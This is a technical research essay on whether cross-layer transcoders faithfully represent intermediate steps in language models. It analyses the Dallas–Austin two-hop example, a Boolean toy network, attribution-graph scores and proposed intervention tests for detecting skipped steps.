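These measurements come from a different Gemma model and different PLTs, so they do not show that the licence graph is wrong. They do suggest a simple check, which is to compare the weights of each of the two steered verb features with those of all 9,216 neurons in the same MLP layer of Gemma-2-2B. A close match would mean that the network itself contains a unit with nearly the same input and output, which would support the PLT account much better than steering does. Without a match, the features could still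 represent a combination of neurons, but it would be harder to rule out that they are artifacts of the PLT.

The evidence on CLTs is less developed and somewhat more worrying. In the CLTs that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined, features that wrote more to later layers tended to be less similar to any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as a sign that cross-layer connections may not be faithful to the network, but call the result preliminary. They studied only two CLTs, both narrow, and did not test how they respond to interventions. A feature might also resemble no single neuron because it correctly combines the work of several layers.

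General measures of quality do not favour PLTs either. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 with roughly equal numbers of parameters and compared them on 260 prompts. CLTs generally had higher replacement scores, and the results for Llama 3.2 1B were similar. Shortcuts can raise that score, so these results don't show that CLTs are more faithful. But they also give no reason to assume that the PLT graph is correct and that every difference from it is an error in the CLT graph.

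### One missing feature or a systematic problem?

One commenter on the study found the credit curves convincing but the licence example less so, because it could simply mean that the CLT "missed the middle-layer feature in this particular case". Lange replied that missing such features was the study's point. He did not regard this case as a one-off error, because the sparsity penalty favours solutions without them. He added that the researchers were working on more case studies.

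The reply connects the example to the theory, but the example adds little support for it. Every transcoder misses some features, so a CLT could miss the verb features without any systematic bias. A stronger test would take a random sample of PLT features that work across many texts and count how many have a counterpart in the CLT. It would also need to count how many CLT features have a counterpart in the PLTs, since PLTs may miss features just as often. Lange and colleagues report that results that looked robust with PLTs often could not be reproduced with CLTs, and that steering CLT features was often harder than they had expected, but they give no counts.

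Lange also mentioned a finding that the researchers could not yet explain, "that CLTs fail for memorized sequences, when those should be the simplest". He did not say what kind of failure he meant. The finding fits poorly with the incentive argument, which implies that a CLT can most easily use a shortcut on frequent, fixed text. If the CLT reconstructs the MIT licence poorly, its graph may look shallow because much of the computation is in the error nodes.

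Part of the answer may be that the network and the CLT learned from different data. In Olah's experiment, the repetition that led to memorising was in the transcoder's own training data. A CLT usually trains on far less text than the network did, so a passage that appeared thousands of times in the network's training data may be rare in the CLT's. The CLT would then be unlikely to develop features for the passage, even though the network has memorised it. One test of this explanation would be to compare the CLT's errors on memorised passages that are common in its training data with its errors on those that are rare there.

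## From Dallas to Austin: a two-hop chain that remains visible

The CLT graph of the software licence had no feature for the intermediate step, but CLTs don't always leave such steps out. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model predicted " Austin" with 98% probability.

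A person would probably answer in two steps, or hops: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. The model has to answer with the next token, so it can't write the first hop down. It could work out Texas internally or have learned to go straight from Dallas to Austin, and the CLT graph contains both routes.

### The Texas step in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The researchers used a CLT with 30 million features. According to Ameisen and colleagues, their largest CLT for this model has about 235 active features per token and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. Lindsey and colleagues sorted the features in the Dallas graph by hand into groups with similar roles, and found these main paths:

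```
Dallas, state --> Texas ----------+
                                  +--> say Austin --> " Austin"
capital --------> say a capital --+

Dallas ------------------------------> say Austin
```

The Texas and "say a capital" groups also have arrows directly to the output. The Texas features relate to various aspects of the state, and none is specific to Dallas or Austin. The researchers used some judgement in grouping features. For example, one "say Austin" feature is active on landmarks in central Texas, but they put it in that group because its main effect on this prompt is to promote " Austin".

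The researchers then tested the graph on the real model by inhibiting one group of features at a time, setting each feature to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but had little effect on "say a capital". The model then answered with other state capitals, mainly Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%). Inhibiting the capital features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left the Texas features largely unchanged.

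The method guarantees some of these effects. Lindsey and colleagues change a feature's output over a range of layers and hold the MLP outputs in that range fixed apart from this change, so a feature that reads the residual stream within the range responds exactly as the direct arrows in the graph imply. Only changes in later features and in the model's answer can show that the graph is wrong. The researchers therefore give the most weight to changes in the answer.

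The most informative changes came from replacing Texas. The researchers ran a similar prompt about Oakland, which activated features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, set the Texas features to −2 times their normal strength and switched on the California features. The model answered " Sacramento". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* includes five such replacements:

| Replacement for Texas | City in the source prompt | Strength of the new features | Answer | Probability |
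|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | Savannah | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | Shanghai | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

This is better evidence than steering the verb features in the licence example, because those features directly raised the scores of the words the researchers were measuring. Here, the researchers put in a state and got its capital without switching on any "say Sacramento" features. A general association with California would favour Los Angeles at least as much as Sacramento, so the model must have combined the new state with the request for a capital.

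However, the replacement doesn't fully establish where the second hop happens. A CLT feature for California can write to every later layer, and some of those writes may already favour Sacramento. If the intervention includes them, the CLT has supplied part of the second hop. Ending the intervention at an earlier layer would leave more of the second hop to the network.

The strong negative factor also makes it hard to judge the direct path. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the request for a capital gives every state capital 5 points, the Texas features give Austin 6 more, and the direct path from Dallas gives Austin another 4. If the California features do for Sacramento what the Texas features do for Austin, the scores are:

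| Texas features | California features | Austin | Sacramento |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Off | 15 | 5 |
| Off | Off | 9 | 5 |
| −2× | Off | −3 | 5 |
| −2× | 2× | −3 | 17 |

In this example, the direct path alone would keep Austin ahead if the Texas features were turned off. At −2×, they subtract 12 points from Austin instead of adding 6, which hides the direct path's effect. The experiment shows that the Texas features can determine the answer, but not that they are necessary for the model to reach Austin.

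The graph shows that CLTs don't always collapse a chain into its first step. It can't show how often they do, because the researchers chose their examples from the prompts where the method worked. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If a shortcut had removed the intermediate features from a graph, the graph would probably have seemed less interesting and been less likely to appear in the paper.

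### Which transcoder the Gemma replication used

Hanna and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B, the model from the licence example. They also found Texas features, and California features on the Oakland prompt. Setting the Texas features to −4 times their normal strength and the California features to 10 times theirs, over layers 16 to 21, changed the most likely answer from Austin to Sacramento:

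| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| " Austin" | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| " Sacramento" | below 3.6% | 30.3% |
| " San" | below 3.6% | 11.2% |

The rise of " San" is probably due to cities such as San Francisco and San Diego. If so, the California features promote Californian places in general, and Gemma is less successful than Haiku at narrowing them down to the capital.

The graph that Hanna and colleagues link to for their replication almost certainly comes from PLTs, so it probably isn't a second example of a CLT preserving the Texas step, although they write that they used their CLT with 2.5 million features. Hanna and Piotrowski's *Circuit Tracer Transcoders* lists about 98,000 features per layer for that CLT, but all 21 features selected in the graph have numbers below 16,384. Only about one in six of the CLT's features has a number that low, so it is extremely unlikely that all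 21 would by chance. The smaller open CLT does have 16,384 features per layer, but Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features and graphs, lists the graph under Gemma Scope's per-layer transcoders. The intervention may still have used the CLT.

In their survey of circuit research, Lindsey and colleagues describe a Gemma-2-2B graph for a differently worded prompt, "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The graph has Texas features followed by "say Austin" features, as well as direct paths from Dallas to Austin. They don't specify which transcoder they used. The first release of the *circuit-tracer* library used PLTs, and support for CLTs came later.

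Claude 3.5 Haiku is therefore the only case here in which a CLT clearly kept the Texas step. The evidence for Gemma is compatible with a CLT that leaves that step out, which would fit Lange and colleagues' credit curves, where nearly all the credit in Gemma's CLT graphs went to the first two layers.

Comparing CLT and PLT graphs of the same Gemma prompt would show whether the CLT leaves Texas out. In the PLT graph, the Texas features are all at the token " Dallas", in layers 4, 7, 14, 16, 19 and 20. If the later ones mostly repeat the earlier ones, a CLT that only merged copies would still have a Texas feature at around layer 4. A CLT that had absorbed Texas into an earlier feature would have only Dallas features at that token. Neuronpedia lists a possible candidate for that earlier feature, in layer 0 of the larger CLT, with the automatic label "Dallas". If the vectors it writes to later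 layers closely match those of the PLT's Texas features in the same layers, it has replaced at least part of what those features write.

### What the direct arrow from Dallas could be

Lindsey and colleagues call the arrow from Dallas to "say Austin" a "shortcut". They conclude that Haiku itself takes this more direct route as well as reasoning in two steps. But the arrow could also come from a shortcut feature, which would mean that the CLT skips a step the model takes.

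The formula for the weight of an arrow helps to separate the possibilities. We can split it into what the source feature writes at its own layer and what it writes at later ones:

$$\begin{aligned} A_{s \to t} = {} & a_s \big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell_s}\big)^{\top} J_{\ell_s \to t}\, W_{\text{enc},t} \\ & + a_s \sum_{\ell_s < \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\big)^{\top} J_{\ell \to t}\, W_{\text{enc},t} \end{aligned}$$

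Here $s$ is a Dallas feature and $t$ is a "say Austin" feature. In the first line, the Dallas feature writes once, and the residual stream and attention heads carry the result to the "say Austin" feature without involving any later MLP layer. Ameisen and colleagues interpret some direct arrows this way in their graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which the 18-layer model completes with "basketball". Features for Michael Jordan have arrows straight to the output, as well as a path through basketball features.

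The second line complicates this interpretation because a Dallas feature's write to layer 15 stands for part of what the real MLP at layer 15 produces. The arrow passes through no other feature in the replacement model, but it may represent computation by many MLP layers in the network. PLTs have only the first line, so if the Gemma graph in the survey came from PLTs, features that write across layers can't explain its direct arrows.

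Even when most of the weight is in the second line, there are two main explanations. The network may have learned to associate the two cities, so that a late MLP layer responds to Dallas by writing something that favours Austin. Or the late layer may respond to Texas, and the CLT may attribute its output to the earlier Dallas feature. The arrow would then represent the two-hop route through a shortcut feature, even though the graph shows it as a separate route.

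Two interventions on the original network would distinguish these explanations. Both keep the attention patterns fixed. The first removes what the Dallas feature writes at its own layer and holds all later MLP outputs at their normal values. The second leaves Dallas in place, removes Texas from what the later MLP layers read, and lets those layers recompute their outputs.

| Origin of the direct arrow | Remove the Dallas feature's own-layer write, later MLPs fixed | Remove Texas from the input of later MLPs |
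|---|---|---|
| Attention and residual connections | "Say Austin" weakens | The direct contribution remains |
| Association learned by later MLPs | Little change | The late outputs credited to Dallas remain |
| Shortcut feature | Little change | The late outputs credited to Dallas disappear |

A mixture would give intermediate results, and most real arrows are probably mixtures. The second test also requires removing Texas completely without damaging Dallas. Switching off the CLT's Texas features may not be enough, because the CLT doesn't reconstruct all of the network's activity. One could instead estimate a direction for Texas by comparing prompts about many Texan cities with prompts about cities elsewhere, and set the activity along that direction to its average value. This would also avoid the problem with a factor of −2.

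Texas can also disappear from a path harmlessly. If an MLP layer reads Dallas directly and writes Texas, a CLT can correctly represent this as an output of an earlier Dallas feature. The "say Austin" feature could then read Texas from the stream, and the graph would have an arrow from Dallas to "say Austin" with no Texas node between them. The graph would lack a label for Texas but would still respond correctly if someone removed Texas from the stream.

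Attribution graphs can also miss steps because they keep attention patterns fixed and leave out whatever influenced them. For example, the words "capital" and "state" may affect which earlier tokens the attention heads attend to. Ameisen and colleagues describe a similar gap in a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. Their graph traces the answer "B" to a feature active on the correct option, but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. PLT graphs also keep attention fixed, so comparing the two kinds of transcoder would not reveal such a step.

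### Why token positions protect part of the chain

The architecture suggests why the Dallas chain might survive better than the one in the Boolean network. A CLT feature can't use information that attention hasn't yet brought to its token position, and it can't write to MLP outputs at other positions. Suppose a late MLP layer combines two facts, and attention delivers the second fact only at layer 12. Earlier features at that position can't detect the combination, and features at the second fact's original position can't write the result where the network produces it.

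We can see this by changing the Boolean network so that $a$ and $b$ are at one token and $c$ and $d$ are at the next. Layer 0 computes the XOR of each pair at its own token, and attention then moves the first result to the second token, where layer 1 computes the AND. A layer-0 feature at the second token can detect whether $c$ and $d$ differ, but it has no access to $a$ and $b$. It therefore can't produce the final result, and the CLT needs a feature in layer 1.

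Attention prevents a complete shortcut here, but an early feature could still make a useful guess. If all inputs are equally frequent, the result is TRUE half the time when $c$ and $d$ differ, and never when they are equal. A layer-0 feature that wrote 0.5 whenever they differed would account for a third of the variance in the result. Early guesses could be much better in natural text, where nearby words often predict each other.

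In the Dallas prompt, the two hops aren't equally protected from being skipped. The PLT graph for Gemma has its Texas features at " Dallas" and most of its features for saying a capital at " is", the last token. The second hop needs information about both the place and the request for a capital, so a CLT can't complete it at " is" until attention has brought both there. But attention might also bring Dallas itself, and a feature at " is" could then detect "Dallas" together with "capital" and write Austin, skipping Texas.

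The first hop is easier to collapse because Dallas and Texas are at the same token. Since Dallas usually implies Texas, a Dallas feature could write the Texas information into later layers at almost no extra sparsity penalty. We would therefore expect few separate Texas features at this position if the incentive argument is right. If Haiku's Texas features are also at " Dallas", their presence counts against a strong version of that argument. They may remain because the "state" features contribute to Texas in Haiku's graph. How strongly the model represents Texas may then depend on the rest of the sentence, and a first-layer feature has only partial access to that information.

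Word order also affects where the model can work out the answer. In "the capital of the state containing Dallas", "capital" comes before " Dallas", so attention can bring it to that token, and the model could in principle work out Austin there. Features at " Dallas" can't use information from "capital" when the prompt is "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", because the word comes later. The survey still found direct paths from Dallas to Austin with this wording. These paths must either begin with a general association between the cities or combine Dallas with "capital" at a later token.

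An intermediate feature also survives when Haiku rhymes, and there too the chain crosses positions. When the model completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", its CLT graph has features for "rabbit" at the line break, and these contribute to the prediction of " rabbit" at the end of the second line. Suppressing them made the model finish with "habit" 95% of the time. A feature at the last word can't replace the computation at the line break because it can't write to that earlier position. However, the researchers found such planning features in only about half of the poems they examined, and they don't know whether the CLT missed them in the others or the model had not planned.

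The idea that attention protects these chains is an inference from the architecture, which the Haiku experiments did not test. Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier work that found genuine multi-hop reasoning to varying degrees in different contexts, but evidence that a model reasons in two hops doesn't show whether a CLT preserves them. Researchers could test this directly by training CLTs and PLTs on the two versions of the Boolean network, then on small trained transformers that solve the same task with the inputs at one token or spread over several. If token positions provide the protection, the CLT should lose more intermediate features than the PLTs when all the inputs are at one token, and the later attention brings the inputs together, the smaller this difference should be.

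## What a shortcut conceals and how to test for one

When a CLT graph leaves out an intermediate feature, researchers can't examine that feature or change it. In the Dallas example, the best evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku reasons in two steps came from replacing its Texas features with features for other places. If the CLT had gone straight from Dallas to Austin, the graph would have had no Texas features to replace, and probably nobody would have thought of the experiment. And if the model had named the wrong city, the researchers could not have told from the graph whether it had picked the wrong state or the wrong city for the right state.

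A missing step can also make reasoning look like recall. The paper on the Boolean experiment raises this concern about using CLTs to check whether a model calculates the answer to a maths problem or matches it to a memorised pattern, and whether the reasoning a model writes out reflects its internal computation. If CLTs tend to turn steps into lookups, a graph without intermediate steps is weak evidence that the model memorised its answer. A graph with such steps is better evidence of stepwise computation, because the CLT kept them even though its training favours dropping them.

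### An input that the lookup table gets wrong

One commenter on the Boolean experiment suggested running the CLT on inputs other than +1 and −1, to see whether it still matched the network and whether the PLTs did better. We can run this test by hand for the 12-pattern table that also writes $i$, though the trained CLT had eight features and might behave differently.

Take $a = 1.5$, $b = -1.5$ and $c = d = 0$. The network computes

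$$e = \text{ReLU}(1.5 + 1.5 - 1) = 2, \qquad f = g = h = 0, \qquad i = \text{ReLU}(2 - 1) = 1$$

The table compares the input with each of its patterns. For the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1), the result is

$$\text{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3) = \text{ReLU}(3 - 3) = 0$$

The other three patterns that begin with 1, −1 also give 0, and the remaining patterns give lower values. No feature is active, so the table gives $i = 0$.

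The network's answer is arguably a mistake, because $c$ equals $d$ and the second XOR should be false. Layer 1 only adds up $e$ to $h$, and here $a$ and $b$ are so far apart that one pair counts as two. Someone who knew the two steps could have predicted this flaw, but the lookup table alone gives no reason to expect it.

The result depends partly on the offset of 3 in the table's features. Any offset from 2 to just under 4 fits the 16 training inputs if the decoder vectors are rescaled to match. At exactly 2, the table gives the correct $i$ for the new input, but it sets $g$ and $h$ to 0.5 when they are 0 in the network. The table therefore gets something wrong with any offset that fits the training inputs. By contrast, a PLT feature that reads the network's own values and weights $e$ to $h$ equally receives a total of 2, the same as on an ordinary TRUE input, so it gives $i = 1$.

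Ameisen and colleagues warn of this kind of failure. They write that even a CLT with no error on its training data might have learned a different function from the network's, and so might make large errors on unfamiliar inputs. They hope that varied training data and the need to match every layer will reduce the risk. The Boolean CLT also had to match every layer, but its data contained only 16 inputs.

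On the new input, the error nodes would contain whatever the table missed. A shortcut that is invisible on ordinary text may therefore show up as reconstruction error on unusual text. But unusual text also causes errors for other reasons. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. They attribute this to how different the text is from ordinary prompts, and we can't infer anything about skipped steps from it.

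### Does it matter if the predictions are right?

The commenter cared about unfaithfulness only if it led to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. One of the researchers agreed that a faithful replacement should behave like the original on new data, but thought faithfulness required more, as in his example of the two multiplication methods. The commenter repeated his position and said he did not want to argue about definitions.

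The two positions are closer than they seem if we count interventions as unfamiliar inputs. When researchers remove the model's representation of Texas but leave the one for Dallas, the later layers receive a combination that ordinary text may never produce. Anyone who plans to steer or edit a model needs correct predictions for such cases, and therefore needs to know which layers depend on which. The commenter's standard is enough in principle for someone who only wants to predict the model's answers to new text. But nobody can test every text, and a correct account of the steps is one of the few reasons to trust predictions about untested text.

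### Why the usual scores miss a skipped step

Researchers often judge attribution graphs by two scores that Ameisen and colleagues introduced. Both start from the absolute weights of the arrows, scaled so that the arrows into each node add up to 1. Let $S_{v,u}$ be the share of node $v$'s input that comes directly from node $u$. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and the matrix

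$$P = S + S^2 + S^3 + \cdots$$

adds up the strengths of all paths between each pair of nodes. For an output token $t$, the replacement score is

$$\text{Replacement} = \sum_{k \,\in\, \text{tokens}} P_{t,k}$$

Every path traced back from the output ends at either a prompt token or an error node. The replacement score is the share of total path strength carried by paths that reach a token through features alone.

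The completeness score looks at one node at a time. If $f_v$ is the share of node $v$'s direct input that comes from features and tokens, then

$$\text{Completeness} = \frac{\sum_v P_{t,v}\, f_v}{\sum_v P_{t,v}}$$

where the output node itself counts with a weight of 1. This is an average of $f_v$ that gives more weight to nodes with more influence on the output.

Suppose every node receives 90% of its input from features and tokens and 10% from error nodes. A one-step path keeps 90% of the influence, while a three-step path keeps $0.9^3$, or about 73%. The completeness score is 90% in both cases. A CLT that replaces three real steps with one can therefore raise the replacement score from 73% to 90% without describing any node better.

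Both scores measure how much influence avoids the error nodes, not whether the features depend on each other as the network's layers do. On the Boolean network, the CLT and the PLTs reconstruct everything perfectly, so no influence comes from error nodes and both would get 1 on each score.

In their 2025 survey, Lindsey and colleagues found higher replacement scores for CLTs than for PLTs, though they call the PLTs' performance "not dramatically worse". The difference is therefore hard to interpret because the score doesn't separate the effects of better features, merged copies and skipped steps.

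The same problem affects comparisons between CLTs. The pooled-quota CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base, the best that Zhuo and colleagues trained, scored 0.902 for completeness and 0.617 for replacement. The fixed-quota CLT scored 0.894 and 0.577. The test prompts did not include any whose next token was common, had already appeared in the prompt or was very easy to predict.

These numbers give a rough estimate of path length. If every step were equally complete, the pooled CLT's scores would correspond to a path of about 4.7 steps, because $0.902^{4.7} \approx 0.617$, and the fixed-quota CLT's scores to about 4.9. A path of 4.9 steps with the pooled CLT's completeness would have a replacement score of about 0.60, so by this estimate roughly a third of the improvement comes from shorter paths. This is only a guide, because steps in real graphs vary widely in completeness, and it does not show whether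 the paths became shorter by merging copies or by skipping steps.

A closer match to the network's final predictions wouldn't settle the question either. In their survey, Lindsey and colleagues describe fine-tuning a set of GPT-2 transcoders to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The KL divergence between the two, which is zero when the predicted probabilities are identical, fell from 0.33 to 0.20. But the replacement score, another common measure of quality, got worse, falling from 0.723 to 0.705. Neither measure involves disturbing the network to see how it responds.

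### A conclusion that rests on early-to-late connections

These problems matter most when researchers draw conclusions from arrows that run directly from early features to late ones. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) do this in part of *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, which studies English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They trained small models on text that was 20% to 90% English, with the rest split evenly among the other languages, and also examined Llama 3.2 1B.

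In all but the smallest models, features in the middle layers tended to be active in several languages, while early and late features were more specific to one language. A small group of late features influenced which language the model wrote in, and some of them were active on more than half of the tokens in their language. In the graphs, these late features received input directly from early features and the tokens. Harrasse and colleagues conclude that the late features read the language linearly from the early layers.

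Their CLTs use Anthropic's penalty on the length of the concatenated decoder vectors, so their training also favors features that write across layers. Every arrow in an attribution graph is also linear by construction, even if it represents the work of many MLP layers. The arrows would look the same whether information about the language stayed in the residual stream or the middle layers kept renewing it. They could also look the same if the middle layers turned it into something else that the late features then read. The CLT would have skipped a step only in this last case.

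Harrasse and colleagues tested the late features by setting those for one language to zero and adding those for another, with activations taken from translated prompts. The correct word in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking. To make it the model's top prediction, they usually had to change more features or search for the right intervention strength.

This is good evidence that the late features help control the output language. But the intervention begins at the late features, so its result does not depend on where they normally get their input. The replacement scores, between 0.75 and 0.8, can't establish the source of that input either.

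The direct connection is still quite plausible. A model can often recognise a language from a few words, and the language usually stays the same for the rest of the text. A CLT can merge information that persists in this way without skipping a step. One could test this by replacing French with German in the input to the middle MLP layers, while leaving the tokens and the rest of the residual stream unchanged. If the late features switched to German, they would depend on what the middle layers do with the information. If they stayed French, the connection would be direct.

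The main finding, that the middle layers share features across languages, relies less on these arrows. It held for different mixtures of languages, including one without English, and Harrasse and colleagues cite earlier work that found shared grammatical features. Merging could still exaggerate the pattern, because if a CLT represents a persistent French feature only at the layer where it first appears, the middle layers will seem to have fewer French features than they do. Training PLTs on the same models would show how large this effect is.

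### Signs of a shortcut

The easiest test is to count the active features in each layer. It requires no interventions and covers a whole dataset at once, but merging copies of a feature across layers also lowers the counts in later layers. The write-up of the Boolean experiment describes a layer with clearly active neurons and no active CLT features as a particularly strong sign of a skipped step. However, neurons are also active in a layer that only amplifies features from earlier layers, and a CLT can correctly merge that amplification into the earlier features. The count therefore helps to decide which layers to examine, but it can't establish whether they contain a skipped step.

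The same researchers also consider penalising uneven counts during training. They point out that this might force unnecessary features into layers that do very little. It would also make the counts useless as a test, because they would be fairly even whether or not the CLT had skipped steps.

Comparing CLT and PLT graphs for the same prompt is a more specific test, because it can identify a candidate for the missing feature. Ameisen and colleagues have published both kinds of graph for a sample of prompts, including "The opposite of 'hot' is" and fragments of patents. One could count how many intermediate features in the PLT graphs have no counterpart in the CLT graphs. But as the software licence example showed, we can't tell from a difference between the graphs which one is wrong. Agreement isn't conclusive either, because both transcoders can replace a real step with a lookup table.

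Removing a neuron from the network can help test for a shortcut, depending on the neuron. Suppose layer 1 turns A into B and layer 2 turns B into C. Removing the neuron that writes C proves little, as in the Boolean network. Removing the one that writes B is more informative, because the CLT implies that C will survive. But a neuron in a language model usually contributes to many features, so C might disappear for an unrelated reason. B may also be spread over so many neurons that removing one has little effect.

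### Cutting the handoff in a language model

The most decisive test is the one that worked on the Boolean network. It removes B from what layer 2 reads, leaves A in place and lets layer 2 compute its output again. Unlike the other tests, it changes only the connection that the CLT and the network disagree about. The possible results are:

| What the network does | Layer 2's output after the cut | Direction of layer 2's output |
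|---|---|---|
| Both layers build B from A (superposition) | Unchanged | Same as B |
| Layer 2 amplifies B | Disappears | Same as B |
| Layer 2 turns B into C | Disappears | Different from B |

Researchers can't distinguish amplification from a new step using the cut alone. They also need to compare the directions of the two outputs, but this comparison is less reliable in language models because directions drift with depth.

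One could measure the result as follows. Let $y$ be the normal output of the late MLP layer, $y_{\text{cut}}$ its output after the cut, and $v$ the vector that the CLT attributes to the early feature at this layer. Then

$$r = \frac{(y - y_{\text{cut}}) \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}$$

is roughly the fraction of that vector that depended on B. For $i$ in the Boolean network, $r$ is 1 on every TRUE input. For the second network in the earlier comparison, which never uses its intermediate values, $r$ is 0. In a language model, intermediate values would be common, and $r$ could even exceed 1 if other features write in a similar direction.

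The main difficulty is removing B without damaging A, since feature directions in a language model overlap. Suppose the directions for A and B have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.3, and both features are present with strength 1. If we remove everything along B's direction, a neuron that reads A receives only $1 - 0.3^2 = 0.91$ of A's signal. That loss could push the neuron below its threshold. Layer 2's output would then disappear, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that it depended on B.

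Subtracting only the vector that layer 1 wrote for B is safer because it leaves A intact. But this requires an accurate estimate of the vector, which has to come from a transcoder or from comparing many prompts. If the estimate is too small, some of B remains and the subtraction seems to have no effect.

Other parts of the network can also hide the effect of removing B. Several layers or attention heads may write B, so removing one copy leaves the others. Previously inactive components may also compensate for the loss. Removing B also slightly changes the strength of everything else each layer reads, because the layer first divides the residual-stream vector by its length. Researchers can avoid some of these side effects by holding the normalisation factors and attention patterns fixed, but then they no longer observe the network's full natural response.

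Replacing B often works better than removing it. In the Dallas example, one would leave Dallas in the stream, replace Texas with California only in what the late MLP layers read, and check whether those layers begin to push the output towards Sacramento. The layers would still receive a normal amount of information about a state, so the output would be less likely to change just because the input is strange. As a control, one could insert an unrelated feature of the same size.

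All of these versions require a guess about what B is, and a CLT graph with a skipped step may not provide one. A PLT graph can provide a candidate intermediate feature even if the graph is not fully faithful, and cutting the handoff can then show whether the network uses that feature.

### What Anthropic's perturbation experiments could detect

Ameisen and colleagues ran several kinds of intervention to check their graphs, but none was designed to find skipped steps. In one experiment on 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in turn and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A feature's influence along all paths in the graph predicted this change better than its direct arrow to the output or its activation did. A shortcut feature could easily pass this test. If the network needs A to produce C, removing A's effects changes the output, and the CLT correctly predicts this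 even if it has left out B.

They also measured how much switching off one feature changed later features. The Spearman correlation between this change and the influence shown in the graph was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pairs of features in the same order. In three example graphs, they found relatively few pairs with a large effect in the network but little influence in the graph. A skipped step could produce such a pair if B had its own feature, since the graph would show no connection from B to C but removing B would weaken C. Their scarcity is some evidence that CLTs don't often skip steps of this kind.

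The method could miss many shortcuts. When Ameisen and colleagues switched off a feature, they removed its own contribution but otherwise held the MLP outputs fixed at that feature's layer and the next two. If the next layer computes C from B, its output therefore still contains C after B is removed. The Boolean shortcut spans only two adjacent layers, so this experiment would not have detected it.

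The method would also fail if one CLT feature wrote both B and C, as the Boolean CLT's features did, because B would have no separate feature to switch off. Switching off the shared feature would remove both, and everything that reads C would respond just as the graph implies.

As with the Dallas interventions, the method confirms direct arrows almost automatically, so only indirect effects really test the graph. A shortcut replaces the chain from A through B to C with a direct arrow from A to C, which leaves one fewer indirect effect that the experiment could prove wrong.

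Ameisen and colleagues' comparison of the whole local replacement model with the network is more sensitive. They disturbed the residual stream at one token position, either by changing an earlier feature or by adding a vector, and compared the later activations of the two models. If a disturbance changes B after a shortcut feature has read its input, C changes in the network but not in the local replacement model. Skipped steps should therefore add to the differences between the two, which grew from layer to layer in this comparison.

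But these differences have other causes. The normalised squared error was already about 0.4 one layer after the disturbance. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalisation factors explain much of the later disagreement about the size of the changes. PLTs also did not do clearly better than CLTs. We would expect them to if skipped steps were the main source of error, unless PLTs have other weaknesses that cancel the advantage.

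Researchers could modify these experiments to look for shortcuts directly. For each active CLT feature, they would remove only what it writes at its own layer and let the network recompute all the later MLP layers. According to the CLT, the feature's later writes should survive, because its activation was fixed before the removal. $r$ would measure how much of each later write disappears. Writes that disappear and point in a different direction from the removed write would be the best candidates for skipped steps. This test would not require a guess about B, and researchers could automate it for thousands of features. It would miss cases where a different feature writes B, so they would still need to test those with candidates from PLT graphs.
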